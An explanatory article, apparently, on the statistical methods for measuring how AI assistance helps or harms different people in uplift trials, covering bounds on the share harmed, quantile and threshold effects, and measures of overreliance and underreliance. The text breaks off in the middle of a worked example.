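# Measuring who gains and who loses from AI assistance in uplift studies

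## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. Usually, researchers recruit participants, give a random half of them access to AI, have everyone attempt the same task, and compare the two groups' results. Companies, governments and academics run these studies in fields including software engineering, medicine and biology. Some studies test whether AI makes people more productive, and others test whether it would help an untrained person do something dangerous.

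Uplift is the difference that AI access makes to an outcome (a measure of performance), compared with a stated control condition. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial with a typical design at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The trial randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to two groups of five. One group could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 model and the internet, while the control group could use only the internet. Everyone attempted the same three-day laboratory task, and the outcome was whether a person completed it. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it.

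The control condition is part of the definition because the size of the effect depends on it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed researchers who run these trials and found that control conditions vary widely. Some control groups get web search, while others get human experts or different software. One interviewee noted that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants, so a study of the assistants has to state whether its control group keeps the older tool. The word "uplift" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests improvement. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of 33 standards, prefers "treatment effect". Uplift can be zero or negative, and some trials have found that people do worse with AI.

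### Two results for each person

Each participant has two potential outcomes, the result they would get with AI, written Y(1), and the result they would get without it, Y(0). The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the participant's individual effect. If Y is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for failing, the individual effect is +1 for somebody who would finish only with AI, 0 for somebody whose result would be the same either way, and −1 for somebody who would finish only without it.

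Nobody can observe both results. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can see her test score at the end, but not the score she would have had after the same year on the old programme.

The average effect is easier to get at, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means:

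E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average over everybody in the study population. Nobody can observe both results on the left side for the same person, but the right side needs only two separate averages, which different people can supply. Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of the population, so the AI group's mean result estimates E[Y(1)] and the control group's mean estimates E[Y(0)]. Without random assignment, subtracting one mean from the other can give a badly wrong estimate. In a worked example in *Need for individual causal effects*, patients who have surgery live 11 years on average and those who go without it live 5.4 years, yet surgery for everybody would shorten lives by two years on average. This can happen when surgery goes mainly to the patients who benefit from it. People who choose to use AI may likewise be the ones it helps.

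The notation also requires that one person's result not depend on who else has AI. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, use the term "interference" for cases where it does. Interference is common in educational programmes, where participants influence one another. In an uplift study, it happens when someone with AI passes on what she learned to a colleague in the control group.

However, randomisation does not reveal individual effects, even with a larger sample. Suppose 60% of a very large AI group succeed, compared with 20% of the control group. AI may have turned failure into success for 40% of people and harmed nobody, or it may have turned failure into success for 60% and success into failure for 20%. Both populations would produce the same data, because the trial shows how many people succeed in each condition but not whether they are the same people.

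### Parallel-arm and crossover designs

The Los Alamos trial has a parallel-arm design, in which each person works either with AI or without it. In a crossover design, each person works under both conditions, on different tasks and in randomised order. Each person's results with AI are compared with their own results without it, so stable differences in ability between people do not make the estimate less precise. A crossover design therefore usually needs fewer participants.

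A crossover design can measure individual effects only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Holland gives two for the simplest case, where a person goes through the control condition first and the treatment second. The control result must not depend on when it is measured, and the treatment result must not depend on the person having already gone through the control condition. These assumptions are reasonable for a light switch but much less reasonable for a person who gets tired, or who learns a method on the first task and applies it to the second. In an uplift study, people also can't attempt the same task twice without being influenced by the first attempt, and if they are given two different tasks, a difference in results may only mean that one task was harder. Giving each person many tasks makes it possible to estimate that person's average effect across tasks, but the estimate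 is quite noisy.

Uplift studies can also underestimate the benefit of AI if people avoid working without it. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source programmers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. By late 2025, many programmers disliked working without AI so much that the design began to fail. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was disallowed. The missing people and tasks are probably those with the most to gain, so METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. Randomising people instead of tasks would remove much of the incentive to hold tasks back. But more people would refuse to take part, since half the participants would have to give up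 AI altogether, and the study would have less statistical power.

### Being offered AI and using it

Most trials randomise the offer of AI, and participants then decide whether to use it. The effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between everyone who had access and everyone who did not. The effect of use, usually called the complier average causal effect, applies only to people who use the tool because they have access to it.

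The two can differ a great deal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered a medical chatbot to randomly chosen outpatients at a large Chinese hospital, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The outcome was what doctors did rather than how well anybody performed, but the arithmetic is the same as in an uplift study. Only 17% of patients with the offer used the chatbot. The offer lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%. If the offer changed nothing for the patients who ignored it, then the whole fall came from the 17% who did not, and the effect among them must have been

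4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points,

which is the figure that Chen and colleagues report for use. It describes patients who choose to consult a chatbot when they can. These were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and the other 83% might have responded differently.

When some of the control group also use AI, the effect of use is the effect of the offer divided by the difference in use between the groups. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve online. In the AI group, 84% used the assistant. The researchers estimated that 13% of the control group had used some AI against instructions, based on who left the page and whose answers contained traces of a chatbot or grew suddenly from one minute to the next. The difference in use is therefore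 71 percentage points, and the effect of use would be about 1.4 times the effect of the offer.

Which number to use as the uplift depends on the purpose. An employer who plans to make a tool available but optional needs the effect of the offer. Someone who wants to know what the tool does for its users needs the effect of use, which takes stronger assumptions to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the effect of the offer as the main analysis and the effect of use as a check. The distinction matters even more for unequal uplift, meaning variation in the individual effect between people, since a group can show a small effect of the offer just because few of its members opened the tool.

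People who open the AI tool can still overrely on it, by accepting wrong output, or underrely on it, by rejecting or failing to use correct output.

### Measures of the size of an effect

When the outcome is success or failure, researchers express uplift in several ways. The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. The word "risk" comes from medicine and here means probability. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The table below applies all three to the first attempt at Los Alamos and to two groups with invented numbers.

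| | With AI | Without AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, first attempt | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 40 points | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Novices (invented) | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Experts (invented) | 65% | 50% | 15 points | 1.3 | 1.86 |

An odds ratio of 6 here means that people with AI were three times as likely to succeed, not six times. More seriously, experts in the invented rows gain more than novices by the risk difference but less by either ratio. A claim that AI "helps novices most" may therefore depend on the scale, so a study that makes it should also report the success rates.

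The Los Alamos study is far too small to show whether AI helped. If AI had made no difference to anyone, the same four people would have succeeded in either group, and a random split would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups. After a second attempt, four of the five people in the AI group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three of five for the control group, but they describe only one additional success there, which would make two. They present the work as a pilot and do not claim a statistically significant result.

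### What practitioners find difficult

The Los Alamos study is at the small end, but most uplift studies are not very large. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 specialists and interviewed the 16 who agreed, in July and August 2025. The interviewees had worked on 16 distinct studies, of which 15 were randomised trials and six concerned biology. The samples ran from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three exceeded 1,000. Three of the studies will probably never be made public. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and interviews can establish which problems researchers run into but not how much bias each one causes. The problems they describe affect estimates of the average effect quite differently from comparisons between people.

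Participants differ in how well they use AI, and this skill changes quickly. The interviewee from the AI company expected little uplift for a complete newcomer but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning the tools. Random assignment balances this skill between the groups on average, so it does not systematically bias the average effect. The groups may still be poorly balanced in any single trial. If half of 110 participants are practised users and all are randomly split into two equal groups, the share of practised users will differ between the groups by ten percentage points or more about a quarter of the time.

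Comparisons between people are harder to interpret, because researchers can randomise access to AI but not skill. If experienced biologists gain more than students, the reason may be their knowledge of biology or their greater experience with chatbots, and the trial alone cannot separate the two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names AI skill and subject expertise as the strongest expected moderators. A moderator is a characteristic, measured before people receive AI, that predicts the size of the effect. The paper advises researchers to measure both beforehand and to randomise separately within levels of each. Some interviewees favour training everyone to use AI first, which narrows differences in AI skill but means the result applies to trained users rather than the public as it is.

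Participants in an uplift study's control group may use AI anyway. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group usually cannot obtain the drug. Such cheating generally pulls the estimated effect of access towards zero, whether AI helps or harms. It distorts comparisons between groups only if they differ in how much they cheat or in how much they use the tool when they have it. Suppose using AI adds 20 points for novices and experts alike, but the difference in use between the AI and control groups is 80 percentage points among novices and 50 among experts. The trial would then show uplift of 16 points for novices and 10 for experts, even though both benefit equally from using AI. Cruces and colleagues were able to check for this distortion. Estimated cheating was 11% among less educated participants and 15% among the more educated, but the more educated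 also used the assistant more when they had it, so the difference in use was almost the same, at 70 and 71 percentage points. Other researchers lend out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty after the study so that participants can confess without penalty.

Models also change during a study, often without notice. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity trial found that a model had begun to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the change reaches all participants at the same point in their work, the average effect remains valid, but it is the effect of a product that changed over those months rather than of one fixed model. If a trial tests students in spring and professionals in autumn, researchers may mistake a difference between model versions for a difference between the groups. Using the same version throughout the study avoids this problem, but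 only the developer can guarantee that it stays fixed.

The last difficulty is that users may improve with practice. One interviewee complained that people conflate how well users perform with AI now with how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A sound trial measures current performance, but safety decisions often depend on later performance, since a company that releases a model cannot stop people from getting better at using it. The average effect may therefore be too low as a forecast, even if it was correct at the time of the trial. A gap between two groups may also shrink if the less practised group catches up, or widen if it does not.

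Repeating the trial later does not isolate the effect of practice. In METR's first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Among the ten programmers who returned for the second study, the estimate was 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. By then the programmers had more practice, but they also had better tools and were keeping some of the tasks on which AI would have helped them most out of the study.

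## How an average can hide gains and losses

An average effect of five points can come from very different effects on individuals. AI might add five points to everyone's score, or it might add 30 points for half the population and subtract 20 for the other half, which also averages to five ((30 − 20) ÷ 2 = 5). In the invented population below, half the people would score 40 without AI and half would score 65.

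| | Without AI | With AI, if everyone gains 5 | With AI, if half gain 30 and half lose 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 40 | 45 | 70 |
| Stronger half | 65 | 70 | 45 |
| Mean | 52.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

A parallel-arm trial that recorded only final scores could not distinguish the two cases, however many people took part, because half the AI group would score 45 and half would score 70 in both. The last column describes a mixture of two types of user, but we can't tell from the scores which type each person is. A test before the trial would distinguish the cases by showing whether the people who score 70 with AI were weak or strong to begin with.

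Unequal effects often change the spread of scores. If weak and strong people had been equally likely to have the gains and losses in the last column, the AI group's scores would have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 28, compared with 12.5 in the control group. A marked difference in spread therefore suggests that the effect varies, as *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* points out for drug trials. But the table shows that the spread can be equal even when the effect varies, and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) concludes that researchers generally cannot estimate how much individual effects vary.

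### The Kenyan business trial

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report a trial in which the average effect was near zero, but one group lost and another probably gained. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook ads and followed them from May to November 2023. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. They randomly assigned 322 owners to get an AI business adviser on WhatsApp, which ran on GPT-4. The other 318 got a standard business guide as a kind of placebo. Owners rarely use such guides, and only one of the 640 mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

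The researchers surveyed participants four times after handing out the adviser and combined their weekly and monthly revenue and profit into an index. The adviser's average effect on this index was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Average monthly profit afterwards was 25,987 Kenyan shillings with the adviser and 25,699 without it.

The researchers had registered a plan to compare owners whose performance before the trial was above the median with those below it. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made the weaker half do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger half do over 15% better. (The 2024 working paper put the loss at 8%.) The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. In the online appendix, Otis and colleagues report p-values,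 corrected for the number of tests they ran, of 0.02 for the loss, 0.02 for the difference between the halves and 0.09 for the gain. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.

The same appendix contains a hint of the split that does not depend on dividing the owners. Before the trial, the standard deviation of monthly profits was similar in the two groups, at 23,807 shillings in the AI group and 23,021 in the control group. Afterwards it was 34,083 in the AI group and 27,924 in the control group. Profits would spread out like this if strong businesses gained and weak ones lost, though a few very profitable businesses could also produce the difference.

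About 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones sent the adviser at least one message, so uptake does not explain the gap. The two groups also asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, about 24 per owner on average, but acted on different ones. Weaker owners turned more often to price cuts and advertising, which 39% of them mentioned without the adviser and about 51% with it. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so these choices are a plausible but not established explanation for the gap.

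The trial is an early one, so it cannot show whether weaker owners would still lose with a current model. If they lose because they have trouble choosing among suggestions, a better model would help only to the extent that it left out bad suggestions or had more information about the business. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School in 2026 that there is some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers warn that an average "can conceal meaningful harms for specific groups". The results for the weaker and stronger halves are also averages, so some weaker owners may have gained from the adviser and some stronger ones may have lost, and the trial does not show how many.

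### Bounds on the share harmed

For a pass/fail outcome, simple arithmetic puts limits on how many people AI harms. Write p0 for the success rate without AI and p1 for the rate with it. Everyone belongs to one of four types: people who succeed either way, people who succeed only with AI (helped), people who succeed only without it (harmed), and people who fail either way. The success rate with AI counts the first type and the helped, and the rate without AI counts the first type and the harmed. Subtracting one from the other gives

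share helped − share harmed = p1 − p0.

A trial estimates the right side but not the two shares on the left. If d is the share harmed, the other three shares follow from it:

- succeed either way: p0 − d
- helped: p1 − p0 + d
- fail either way: 1 − p1 − d

None of these can be negative, and neither can d. The share harmed must therefore satisfy

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ d ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

Adding p1 − p0 to each limit gives the limits for the share helped, max(0, p1 − p0) and min(p1, 1 − p0). Statisticians call these Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves that they are sharp for pass/fail outcomes, meaning that no narrower range follows from the two success rates alone.

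*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 55.3% of novices succeeded at a cell-culture task without AI and 68.8% with it. Given these rates, AI could have harmed between 0 and 31.2% of novices and helped between 13.5% and 44.7%. The table shows the two extremes.

| | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
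|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 55.3% | 24.1% |
| Helped | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Harmed | 0% | 31.2% |
| Fail either way | 31.2% | 0% |

The success rates don't rule out the second extreme, but it is hard to believe of biology novices because it requires every one of them to succeed under at least one of the two conditions.

These ranges also assume that the observed rates are exact, but each rate comes from fewer than 80 people. With a 95% confidence interval around each rate, the share harmed could be as high as about 42% and the share helped as high as about 56%. The interval for the difference between the rates runs from about −2 to 29 points, so AI may also have helped nobody. A larger trial would remove this extra uncertainty but leave the original ranges. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops tests of individual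 effects based on the random assignment itself.

The bounds on the share of people harmed are widest when success rates are near the middle. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) considers an experiment in which half the people succeed in each condition. The average effect is zero, but the share harmed could be anywhere from nothing to half. If each person's results under the two conditions were independent, a quarter would be harmed. The bounds are much narrower when success without AI is rare. If only 5% of people can do a task unaided, AI can turn success into failure for at most that 5%.

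### Narrowing the range

Characteristics measured before the trial can considerably narrow the range for the share of people harmed. Kallus applies the same bounds separately to people with each set of characteristics, then averages the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pre-test had divided the cell-culture participants into equal halves, and that AI raised success from 20.6% to 57.6% in the weaker half but lowered it from 90% to 80% in the stronger half. The overall rates are still 55.3% and 68.8%, but at least 10% of the stronger half must have been harmed, which is 5% of all participants. The upper limits on the share harmed are 20.6% for the weaker half and 20% for the stronger, or 20.3% overall. The range is therefore 5% to 20.3%, compared with 0 to 31.2% without the pre-test.

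A characteristic that predicts success equally well in both groups can lower the upper limit on harm even though it isn't a moderator, because few people can be harmed in a subgroup that almost always succeeds with AI or almost never succeeds without it. In practice, this is limited by the uncertainty of success rates in small subgroups. Kallus provides estimation methods that still give valid, though wider, bounds when the model of success rates is partly wrong. He also proves that the range shrinks to a single number only when characteristics perfectly predict success or failure in at least one of the two conditions.

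Another way to narrow the range is to assume something about how a person's two results are related. If people who would succeed without AI are at least as likely as others to succeed with it, the share harmed can be no more than p0 × (1 − p1), which for the cell-culture rates is 17.3% instead of 31.2%. But this assumption fails in the table at the start of this section, where the people who did best without AI did worst with it, and a trial's final scores would not reveal such a reversal.

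The shortcut is also unreliable when the outcome has more than two levels, such as failed, partly completed and completed. In one three-level example from Mandel and Rodan's *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026), better results without treatment go with better results under treatment, yet treatment harms nearly everyone. The shortcut, which treats the two results as independent, would put the share harmed at no more than about seven in eight. Mandel and Rodan identify a stricter condition that makes the calculation valid, but they consider it too strong for many settings.

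Testing the same people repeatedly reduces some of this guesswork. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) sets out a method that needs results from at least three periods. In an uplift study, researchers could test everyone twice without AI and then give some of them access for a third test. The first two tests show how closely people's scores without AI are related from one test to the next. If that relationship would have stayed the same for a third test without AI, the earlier scores give some idea of what the AI users would have scored without it. Researchers can then rule out some combinations of gains and losses, though a range remains.

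The most direct approach is a crossover design, where each person works under both conditions several times. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, recommends this design because repetition separates lasting differences in how people respond from ordinary variation from one occasion to the next. These trials are long and expensive, and what participants learn in one period can still carry over into the next.

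### People who beat both themselves and the AI

When the outcome is a score, researchers can draw stronger conclusions by comparing the groups at every possible pass mark. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this method to study how many people do better with AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

An average score doesn't show whether anyone working with the AI did better than both they and the AI would have done alone. Suppose the AI scores 50 by itself, half of people would score 30 alone, and the other half would score 70. If the weaker people copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average with AI is 60. That is ten points above both the AI's score and people's average without it, but the weaker people only matched the AI, and the stronger ones scored what they would have scored alone.

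For each person, let a be the higher of two scores, the person's own without AI and the AI's. Let b be the person's score with AI. Write Fa(t) for the share of people whose a is no higher than t, and Fb(t) for the share whose b is no higher than t. Baek and colleagues prove that

share of people with b > a ≥ the largest value of Fa(t) − Fb(t), over all scores t.

To see why, suppose that a is 50 or less for 70% of people and b is above 50 for 70% of people. At least 40% of people must then be in both groups, and each of them has a b higher than their a, so they have beaten both standards. Each score t gives a minimum in this way, and the theorem uses the largest. It also covers gains above a chosen size δ, with Fb(t + δ) in place of Fb(t). The same reasoning, with a single pass mark and without the AI's own score, gives the 13.5% minimum for the share of people helped in the cell-culture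 trial.

The theorem holds for distributions of any shape and for any relationship between a and b. It does require that the people observed with and without AI come from the same population, which random assignment ensures on average, and that participants do not affect one another's results. The AI's own score on the task must also be a known, fixed number. Researchers can then calculate a for each person in the group without AI as the higher of that person's score and the AI's.

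Baek and colleagues tested 69 people in a classroom on a game in which players decide how much stock to order for a shop. Each person was due to play three games, each with a different form of help, in a random arrangement. In one, a conventional ordering algorithm recommended a quantity and the player decided. In another, the player also saw a large language model's recommendation, with reasons. In the third, the language model placed the orders and the player could only give it occasional guidance. The researchers applied the theorem to the first two forms of help, and measured the language model's own score by running it 100 times on each game without a human. The comparison group had an algorithm's advice but no language model, so the results do not describe people working entirely unaided.

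Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 60.5% of people beat both standards in the first game, 30.2% in the second and 35.9% in the third. In the second game, people made these gains even though the average of b − a was slightly negative, at −0.012 on a scale where 1 is an optimistic upper limit on profit. The confidence interval for that average includes zero.

These minimums call for some caution because the samples were small, with 95% confidence intervals of 36.0% to 80.5%, 12.0% to 58.0%, and 15.6% to 66.0%. The estimates are also biased upward, because the method looks for the largest gap between two curves and chance alone will open a gap somewhere. The experiment produced 187 results across nine combinations of game and form of help, or about 21 each. Two groups of 21 drawn from one continuous distribution would show a largest gap of about 17 percentage points on average. The first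 estimate is far above that, but the other two are less secure. All three intervals exclude zero, which is little reassurance because the largest gap can never be negative.

### Differences between quantiles

To look beyond the average, researchers often compare quantiles. A quantile is the score below which a given share of people fall, so the median is the 50% quantile. The quantile effect at the median is the median score with AI minus the median score without it. Researchers can calculate the same difference at the 10% or 90% quantile.

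A quantile effect can be read as the effect on people at that position only if AI leaves everyone's rank unchanged. In the table at the start of this section, the lower scores are 40 without AI and 45 with it, and the higher scores are 65 and 70, so the quantile effect is five points throughout. If the weaker half gained 30 points and the stronger half lost 20, the two halves would 
have changed places and nobody's score would have changed by five points.

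According to *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022), ranks are preserved if each person's result with treatment is a non-decreasing function of their result without it. Quantile differences then have the same distribution as individual effects. Otherwise, quantile differences tend to make effects look smaller and more uniform than they are. In the example, the average squared difference between quantiles is 25, while the average squared individual effect is 650. *Partial Identification of Distributional Treatment Effects in Panel Data* (2024) calls rank preservation a very strong assumption. It seems especially doubtful for AI assistance, which may replace some of the skills that produced the original ranking.

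*Verified, not generated* (2026) compares cohorts of students on a university course to estimate the effect of AI study materials that experts had checked. The average gain was 2.34 marks. The bottom fifth of the distribution rose by 8.9 marks, which accounts for about three quarters of the average gain, while the top three fifths barely changed. This does not show that the materials helped weak students most, because the bottom fifth of each cohort contains different students, and nobody assigned them at random. Even if the cohorts were otherwise comparable, the result would show that very low marks had become less common, but not which students had avoided them. Otis and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping businesses according to their performance before the trial.

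Quantile effects are still useful when the question is about the distribution itself. A university that wants fewer students with very low marks can judge its success by the marks at the bottom of the distribution, regardless of which students get them.

### Means and pass marks

Many decisions depend on how many people reach a standard, such as passing a licensing exam or completing a dangerous task. The average may be a poor guide to this number. The success rates below are for the population at the start of this section, under three pass marks.

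| Pass mark | Pass without AI | Pass with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50% | 100% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 68 | 0% | 50% |

The mean rises by five points in every row, and the success rates are the same whether everyone gains five points or half gain 30 and half lose 20. At a pass mark of 60, the success rate does not change in either case. If everyone gains five points, nobody crosses the mark. If half gain 30 and half lose 20, everyone who would have failed now passes and everyone who would have passed now fails.

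A small average gain can also hide large gains by an important minority. Suppose that none of 100 untrained people could finish a dangerous task without AI, and that each would score 40 out of 100 for partial progress. With AI, five of them finish and score 100, while the other 95 are distracted by bad advice and score 38. The mean rises by only 1.1 points, but the five people who finished matter much more to someone assessing the danger. An average can also hide a gap between groups at the top of the scale. In a study by Cruces and colleagues, AI closed 75% of the average gap between less and more educated participants, but only about 13% of the less educated participants reached the top score band with AI, compared with about 21% of the more educated.

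Pass rates can also exaggerate an effect. If many people score just below the pass mark, a trivial improvement will lift them over it and look like a large effect. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* criticises drug trials that count patients who cross such a threshold as "responders", because the count does not show how much anyone improved. A researcher who can set the pass mark after seeing the scores can also make the effect look larger or smaller.

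The choice is harder when outcomes consist of ordered stages. To calculate a mean, researchers must decide how many points each stage is worth, and Mandel and Rodan note that a treatment can look effective under one set of points and useless under another. A single pass mark avoids this problem but discards most of the information. Researchers can instead report the difference in success rates at every stage, having named before the trial which stage matters for the decision.

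## Measuring overreliance and underreliance

The same person can gain from AI on some questions and lose on others. If the outcome is the share of questions answered correctly, researchers can separate the gains from the losses by checking where the AI itself was right. Write a for the AI's accuracy, the share of items (questions or cases) that it gets right. Then

uplift = a × (change in accuracy on items the AI gets right) + (1 − a) × (change in accuracy on items the AI gets wrong).

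Suppose that without AI, people correctly answer 60% of the items the AI gets right and 60% of the items it gets wrong. With AI, they correctly answer 85% of the first group and 30% of the second, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 30. The table shows the result for an AI that is right on 80% of items and for one that is right on half.

| AI's accuracy | Gain where the AI is right | Loss where the AI is wrong | Uplift | Accuracy with AI |
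|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 25 = 20 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | +14 points | 74% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | −2.5 points | 57.5% |

People's responses to right and wrong advice don't differ between the two rows. Given those responses, uplift is positive only if the AI is right more than about 55% of the time. An uplift estimate therefore depends on which questions the researchers chose, and a trial that uses only questions the AI often gets wrong can make a generally useful tool look harmful.

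In a parallel-arm trial, researchers can calculate the two changes only if the AI gives everyone the same answer to each item. They can then sort the control group's answers by whether the AI would have been right.

### Comparison with the AI alone

In the first row of the table, people score 74% with an AI that scores 80% by itself. The AI alone gets every item in one group right and every item in the other group wrong, so

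accuracy with AI − AI's own accuracy = (1 − a) × (accuracy where the AI is wrong) − a × (error rate where the AI is right).

Here that is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 15 = −6 points. Out of 100 items, people correct 6 of the AI's mistakes but get wrong 12 items that the AI got right.

These results can suggest either underreliance or overreliance, depending on the standard used. People would have scored six points more by always accepting the AI's answer, which suggests underreliance. But 14 of their 26 errors are on items where the AI was wrong, which suggests that overreliance is the larger problem. The first conclusion compares people with somebody who always accepts the AI's answer, and the second compares them with somebody who never makes a mistake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in published experiments.

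### Answering first, then seeing the advice

The accuracy figures above do not show whose answers the AI changed. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures this by asking each person a question, showing them the AI's advice, and then asking for a final answer. Most researchers in this field now use this method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them asked for both a first and a final answer.

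The first answer stands in for the one the person would have given without AI, so the design comes close to measuring how AI advice affects each person's answer to each item. The measure is inexact because some people would change their answers on a second look even without advice. A control group that reconsiders its answers without advice would show how often this happens.

The next table shows the design applied to 100 yes/no questions, using the same accuracy figures as before. The AI is right on 80 questions, and the person's first answer differs from the AI's on 44.

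| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 6 |

On the other 56 questions, the first answer matches the AI's, and the person keeps it. Both are right on 48 of these and wrong on eight. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

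- Relative AI reliance is the share of questions on which the person accepts the AI's correct advice, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Here it is 20 ÷ (20 + 12) = 62.5%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of questions on which the person keeps a correct answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. Here it is 6 ÷ (6 + 6) = 50%.

Researchers also calculate an "overreliance rate" in several ways. The simplest version is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person gives as their final answer, which is 14 ÷ 20 = 70%. The 14 include the eight questions that the person had already got wrong without help. Another version counts only questions that the person first got right, which gives 6 ÷ 12 = 50%, or one minus relative self-reliance. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same six questions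 by all 44 initial disagreements, which gives 14%. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if their denominators match.

Other common measures describe how often people follow the AI, whether or not they should. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements where the person switches to the AI's answer. In the example, these are 82% and 59%.

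### Following the AI and judging its advice

A person can raise their relative AI reliance just by accepting more advice of every kind, but this also lowers their relative self-reliance. A simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, is how much more often a person switches to the AI's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. The person in the example switches on 62.5% of disagreements when the AI is right and on 50% when it is wrong, a gap of 12.5 points. For somebody who switches at random, the gap would be zero.

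Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. People therefore switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The researchers read the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it seems more likely that people mostly kept their first answers regardless of what the AI advised.

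Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to the AI's advice 38.9% of the time when it was right and 30.6% of the time when it was wrong. That gap is about seven points wider than without the highlighted words. But each of the four rates has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could easily be chance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers should look at right and wrong advice separately. Adding written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no clear change. The explanations made people follow the AI more, with no sign that the increase was greater for right advice than for wrong. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that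 people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

Guo and colleagues' method separates losses due to following the AI too often or too rarely from losses due to following it on the wrong occasions. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right on each item. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions. Seventy are of a recognisable type, and the AI is right on 90% of those. It is right on only 20% of the other 30.

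- Always following the AI gives 63 + 6 = 69 correct answers.
- The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 70 questions and the person on the 30, and gets 63 + 24 = 87 right.
- A real person follows the AI on half the questions, chosen without regard to type, and gets 50 right.
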